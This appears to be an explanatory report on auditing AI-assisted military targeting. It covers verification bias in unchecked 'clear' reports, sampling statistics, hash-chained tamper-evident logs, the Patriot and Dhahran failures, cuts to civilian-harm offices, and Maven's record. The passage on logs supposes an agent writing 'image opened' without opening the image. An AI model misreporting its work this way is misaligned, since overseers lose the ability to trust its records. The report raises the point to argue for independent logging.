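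Only the captain or a named deputy should be able to order an attack, but anyone with contrary evidence should be able to halt one. If ten people each wrongly call a halt in 2 per cent of real attacks on the ship, and do so independently, at least one of them will stop the response in 18 per cent of attacks. A halt should therefore last a few seconds, long enough for someone to read the disputed measurement, and then lapse unless the reading supports it. A call such as "Stop shooting at us" over a friendly radio circuit should carry more weight, because it is direct evidence from the people under fire. By default, the crew should immediately cease fire against any contacts the call could concern, while still defending the ship against confirmed missiles.

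When IFF is degraded, operators need to see which modes are failing, since when and for which contacts, and the display should show "IFF unavailable" instead of just "unknown". Operators should give no weight to a missing reply. Aircrews also need to know about the failure so that they can use other procedures, such as an agreed route or a voice check with the ship. Kuwait had a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF in 2003, but the Tornado's crew didn't know that it applied to them. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft exchange a query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure.

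The commander who can postpone or change the mission also needs to know when the display and other evidence disagree. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the Truman strike group's equipment and proficiency. According to The War Zone, the Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships, so a fault report from one ship could have warned the rest.

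## Auditing clear reports after the event

After a mission, a unit usually finds out whether its alarms were right, because it sent someone to look, but it seldom finds out whether its clear reports were. In the 2,000-site example, search teams visit the 185 flagged sites and find 90 threats and 95 harmless places. Nobody visits the 1,815 sites reported clear, so the 10 missed threats go unrecorded. An analyst who later reads the search teams' results will see that the system flagged all 90 known threats and may conclude that it misses none.

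Statisticians call this verification bias, and more follow-up of the same kind doesn't correct it. After ten such missions the file would hold 900 threats, all of them flagged. Developers could also make the software worse by retraining it on this file. The file contains many false alarms but no misses, so the retrained system will tend to flag less.

### Checking a random sample

Operators can audit clear reports by checking a random sample of them independently. If staff choose the sites themselves, they may favour places that are easy to reach, and the result won't apply to the other sites.

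If the unit checks 300 of the 1,815 sites, each missed threat has an 83.5 per cent chance of being outside the sample. The chance that all 10 are outside it is 0.835^10, or about 16 per cent. Finding no missed threats in the sample would still rule out more than 16 in total with 95 per cent confidence. This limit is slightly tighter than the one from 3 ÷ n because the sample is a large share of all the sites. Since the search teams found 90 threats, the miss rate would then be at most about 15 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10, the unit would have to check about 470 sites.

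If the auditors find two missed threats in 300 sites, their best estimate is 12 among all the clear reports, but the true number could be from 2 to about 40. They can improve their chance of finding misses by checking a larger share of the reports they have reason to doubt. Suppose 300 of the clear reports rest on images more than a day old, and 6 of the 10 missed threats are among them. Checking 150 of those and 150 of the other 1,515 reduces the chance of finding no miss from 16 to 1 per cent. If the auditors' suspicion is wrong and all 10 are among the reports with newer images, the chance rises to 35 per cent. Because the auditors check half of the older group and about a tenth of the newer one, their estimate of the total must count each miss in the older group as two and each miss in the newer group as about ten.

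An audit needs a method that can detect threats the system can't. In the case with 30 threats underground, 37 of the 1,842 clear reports are false, and a team with mine detectors that checks 300 of the sites reported clear is almost certain to find at least one missed threat. A second camera could detect only the seven missed threats above ground. Even if it detected every one of these at the sites it checked, an audit of 300 sites would have a 29 per cent chance of finding none of them.

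A delay before the audit can distort the count of misses. If the enemy mines 18 sites that the software had correctly reported clear in the week before the auditors arrive, the auditors may blame the software for 28 misses instead of 10. Gunmen may also have left by then, which hides real misses. If the auditors also wrongly report a threat at 1 per cent of harmless sites, a sample of 300 will produce about three false misses, compared with fewer than two real ones on average. Someone should therefore confirm each reported miss before it is counted.

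Three hundred visits are more than the search teams made to the flagged sites, and some of the visits are dangerous. A unit could spread the visits over a month, checking ten sites a day, and pool the results, provided nobody changes the software during that month.

### What the record has to contain

Once an audit finds a missed threat, someone has to work out which step failed. That requires a record made at the time of the report, because people's memories are unreliable and the software may have changed since.

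| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with the date and time of each observation | Whether the system had a recent image of the right place |
| Model and software version, with thresholds | Whether the fault is still present in the current version |
| Exact output of each step | Whether the classifier erred or the summary dropped a caveat |
| Confidence score | Whether scores at that level are usually right |
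| What the operator saw | Whether a warning reached the screen |
| Time spent and images opened | Whether the operator could have checked the evidence |
| Decision, with the name and reason | Who relied on the report, and whether anyone overrode it |

All seven need a shared case number that follows the report from the sensor to the decision. Without one, an auditor may have complete records of detections and strikes but no way to match them.

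The US military appears to have had this problem after it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2–3 February 2024. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from a joint investigation with The Independent, quotes the military's reply to reporters who asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

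Airwars considers the two statements contradictory. Both could be true if the investigators found no sign of AI because their records wouldn't have shown its use. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and says none examined the technology used to choose the target. The spokesperson was speaking about a single strike, so the statement doesn't prove the military lacks records of AI use for other strikes. The agency that runs Maven's computer vision has since introduced a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. An auditor could use that label only if it stays attached when somebody copies the target into a strike list.

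An auditor can't repeat the case with only a version number. The unit also needs a working copy of the model, which a supplier may withdraw, as the order to stop using Claude illustrates. Even the same language model can give different answers to the same input, so the log must contain the answer it gave at the time.

Storage is a weak reason for not keeping images, since 2,000 of them at 5 megabytes each take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Secrecy is a better objection, because an enemy who stole the log would learn which threats the sensors had missed. That risk justifies encrypting the log and limiting access to it, but it doesn't justify having no log.

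### Logs that reveal tampering

People who might be blamed for a false "clear" have a reason to alter the log afterwards. A tamper-evident log lets others detect such changes, though it doesn't prevent them.

The method uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common version, turns any file into a code of 64 characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

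hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, hᵢ is the hash of entry i, and ‖ means the program joins the two pieces of text before hashing them.

Suppose entry 412 reads "site 412: not examined", and someone later changes it to "site 412: clear". The hash of entry 412 changes, so it no longer matches the copy in entry 413. The forger can update that copy, but this changes the hash of entry 413, so they would have to update every later entry in the log too.

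A computer can recalculate all 2,000 entries in less than a second, so the chain alone offers little protection. Somebody outside the unit also has to hold a recent hash. If the unit sends its latest hash to an outside office every hour, a forger can change only the entries logged since the last hash was sent without being detected. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records in this way in 1991. Their company later printed a hash every week in the classified notices of The New York Times, where nobody could change it.

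The hash doesn't reveal any secrets to the outside office, because the office can't reconstruct the log from it. The office could guess very short entries by hashing "clear" and "threat" and comparing the results with the hash it received, but adding random characters to each entry before hashing prevents this.

The chain proves only that nobody changed an entry after the outside office received the hash. If an agent writes "image opened" without opening the image, the log will preserve the false statement. This is another reason to have the software that runs the tools, rather than the agent, write the entries. That software should write one for every site, including those the agent skipped, so that a missing entry is noticeable.

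The unit needs a copy of the log, and the contractor may need one to repair the software, but neither should hold the only copy, because its contents could embarrass either of them. A second full copy could go to the Pentagon's inspector general, whose staff can read classified files and don't report to the commanders involved. But that office can also come under pressure, and President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025. Sending the hashes to a congressional committee as well would make it harder for any one official to have the log changed.

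### How many Scuds did Patriot hit?

Records matter as much for claims of success, as the dispute over Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War illustrates. Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel, and American Patriot batteries tried to shoot them down. During the war, President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. An Army general later told Congress that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths. The official report of 41 interceptions could therefore be true however many Scud warheads reached the ground.

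The Army's project manager for Patriot later claimed success against 70 per cent of the Scuds. In April 1992 GAO, the congressional auditor, testified to Congress that the two main documents behind this figure did not support it (*Operation Desert Storm*, 1992). The Army then revised its assessment and counted warheads as destroyed in about half of the engagements.

In a second report that September, GAO found strong evidence of a kill in only about 9 per cent of cases, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, or radar data showing that the Scud slowed sharply and debris appeared. Another 16 per cent had weaker support, such as computer data indicating that a Patriot had come close. In the report's summary, the 9 per cent is a share of launches in one place and a share of the engagements that the Army counted as kills in another, so it is hard to convert into a number of Scuds.

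The Army hadn't collected the data needed to calculate Patriot's success rate, so neither figure measures it. A missile with no evidence of a hit may still have hit. Some of the weaker evidence came from ground reports that found no damage, which GAO warned could mislead because some searches were less thorough than others. A search team that finds no crater may have looked in the wrong field. The same problem arises when a camera finds no gunman because it is pointing the wrong way.

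#### The evidence from television

Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to settle the matter with news footage. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) summarises his work. He found 31 visible attempts to hit a Scud in more than 140 tapes and judged 24 of them to be clear misses. In the other seven, the Patriot's fireball covered the Scud, and he accepted two as hits and a third as possible. He saw no sign that any Scud warhead had been destroyed.

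Experts from universities, industry and the Army told GAO that such footage couldn't support conclusions in either direction. Television cameras recorded 30 frames a second, while the cameras used in Patriot tests recorded 120 to 250. The two missiles could move up to 70 metres relative to each other while a television camera recorded a single image. The footage lacked depth, and broadcasters may have spliced together shots of different engagements. Postol put the fireball at more than 100 metres across, but a photograph from a daytime test showed a burst of about 10 metres.

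These are serious objections to his exact distances, some of which depended on an assumed missile speed. They are less convincing against his largest estimates, which exceeded 1,800 metres. A single camera can make objects that are far apart look close together, but not the reverse, so the lack of depth should make misses look like hits more often than it makes hits look like misses. But the splicing could have caused errors of any size. GAO relied on interviews and documents and did no technical analysis of the videos itself, and some of its experts came from organisations with a stake in Patriot's reputation.

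Patriot's critics and the Army were both trying to reconstruct results that nobody had properly recorded. GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm Products*, a later summary, concludes that Patriot was less effective than first reported and that the data can't establish its success rate. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) likewise found that many postwar claims about the F-117 aircraft, the Tomahawk missile and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

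#### The missed Scud at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the battery's software. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, and a tenth has no exact form in binary arithmetic. The error was about a ten-millionth of a second per count, but the battery had been running for over 100 hours, and the errors had added up to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the system searched the wrong part of the sky and found nothing.

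Two weeks before the attack, Army officials had received Israeli data indicating that the system lost accuracy when it ran for a long time. An audit had found the fault before it killed anyone, but the corrected software didn't reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm offices

If an AI system reports that no civilians are present at a target and the strike then kills a family, relatives or journalists may tell the military, and its staff can trace the error. This form of audit covers only the deaths that somebody reports, so it isn't random, and it depends on having people to investigate those deaths.

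In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to improve this work, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found in May 2026 that the department had fully achieved none of the objectives by the deadline at the end of September 2025. At least six were mostly complete in February 2025, when two senior officials proposed deep cuts. By April 2026 the defence secretary had not announced a decision on the cuts, but many staff had already left or moved to other jobs and the steering committee had stopped meeting. The Army had also stopped funding a shared database of civilian-harm reports. It had planned to start using the database on 1 October 2025, although user tests had found it still unusable.

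Some gaps that the Inspector General found would also hamper an audit of AI reports. The Joint Staff had set no minimum standard for harm assessments, such as a list of questions that each one must answer. If each assessment had been required to name the software that proposed the target, al-Rawi's family would have had an answer. The Joint Staff also hadn't standardised how certain the intelligence must be before a commander can treat a target as positively identified, so "high confidence" may mean different things in different commands' files.

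The plan's status reports were also a problem. Offices entered their own progress in a tracking tool, and an official told the inspectors that the data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had checked the commands' entries against documents. The inspectors couldn't confirm this because officials had denied them access to the tool.

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, replied that the department was obeying the law because it had named a responsible official and its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence still had full-time staff. The Inspector General disagreed, because the law also requires that official to oversee a policy for investigating reports and recording them uniformly. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that some of the disruption came from reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm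 reduction program* (2026). Rose and Allam reported in August that the Pentagon might partly restore the work (*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, 2026).

The centre's staff was cut from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and Central Command's team from ten to one, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Officials told the outlet that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. The Pentagon has not released its separate inquiry into that strike.

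Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that he knew of one active investigation of civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used in Iran. He also said the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) connects this inability to the loss of the database. One investigation provides almost no evidence about the other 13,628 munitions. If staff picked 300 munitions at random, examined each strike thoroughly and found no civilian harm, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 in 100 of all the munitions had caused any.

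While it lost staff, the centre also developed an AI assistant that analyses data on civilians near an operation. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time to produce an assessment by 97 per cent. That could free staff to check more sites. A defence official told The Intercept that a related tool in Maven gave civilians a "better layer of protection". But the 97 per cent figure measures only speed, and if the assistant misses a school, targeting staff will receive a false "no civilians" report sooner.

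Official and outside counts of civilian deaths differ widely. The military acknowledged killing 153 civilians worldwide in 2025, excluding its strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars recorded reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in Yemen alone that spring. Airwars may have included some deaths that American strikes didn't cause, and the military may have undercounted the deaths its strikes caused.

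### Maven's early years in Somalia

The gap is even wider in Somalia, where American forces have fought the armed group al-Shabaab for almost two decades. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that the campaign killed between 91 and 167 civilians in 37 incidents. The US military has confirmed five deaths. The Airwars estimate counts only incidents that the US has confirmed or for which Airwars rates the local reporting as at least fair.

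Part of the difference comes from the standard of proof. US Africa Command investigated reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths near the town of Jamaame in November 2025 and confirmed that it had carried out strikes in the area. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*, relaying Al Jazeera, reports that the command found the evidence fell short of a preponderance, meaning it did not show that the reports were more likely than not to be true. A UN-led network recorded 12 deaths there, but its figures also cover ground fighting, so they don't show who was responsible. The standard is reasonable for a single case but distorts a total. If ten reports each have a 40 per cent chance of being true, four are true on average, but the official count is zero.

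The first official account can also be wrong. On 1 April 2018 a drone strike near El Buur killed five people, whom the military described as terrorists. They included a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter, and the military admitted the two deaths a year later. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023) quotes the military's own review, released under a freedom of information request. According to the review, the analysts had felt pressured to strike quickly and had disagreed about who was in the vehicle. Both facts are public only because someone wrote the disagreement down.

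That strike came four months after Maven's algorithms reached Baledogle, the airbase in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. The published account of the review does not indicate whether Maven played a part.

Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, which is relevant to whether the technology made such errors rarer. The study, which Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November 2026, takes the arrival date, December 2017, from Katrina Manson's book. The number of strikes that Maven assisted remains classified, so outsiders can compare the periods before and after that date, but not strikes with and without Maven.

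Comparing civilian deaths before and after Maven arrived can't isolate its effect, because other things changed too. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in President Obama's eight years and 219 in Trump's first four. If strikes went from 20 to 80 a year and each killed half as many civilians on average, total deaths would still double. Harm per strike is a better measure, but looser rules could raise that too. Local reporting may also have improved, which would increase the recorded deaths in the later period even if the actual number stayed the same.

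A large improvement from Maven might have been visible despite these other changes, but they could easily have hidden a small one.

Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which Maven's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly found a vehicle, and nobody found out that the men inside were civilians.

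The military could do a much better study than any outsider. It could compare civilian harm with and without Maven in strikes from the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. It would need to know which strikes Maven had assisted, and it said it didn't know whether Maven had assisted the 2024 strike that killed al-Rawi.
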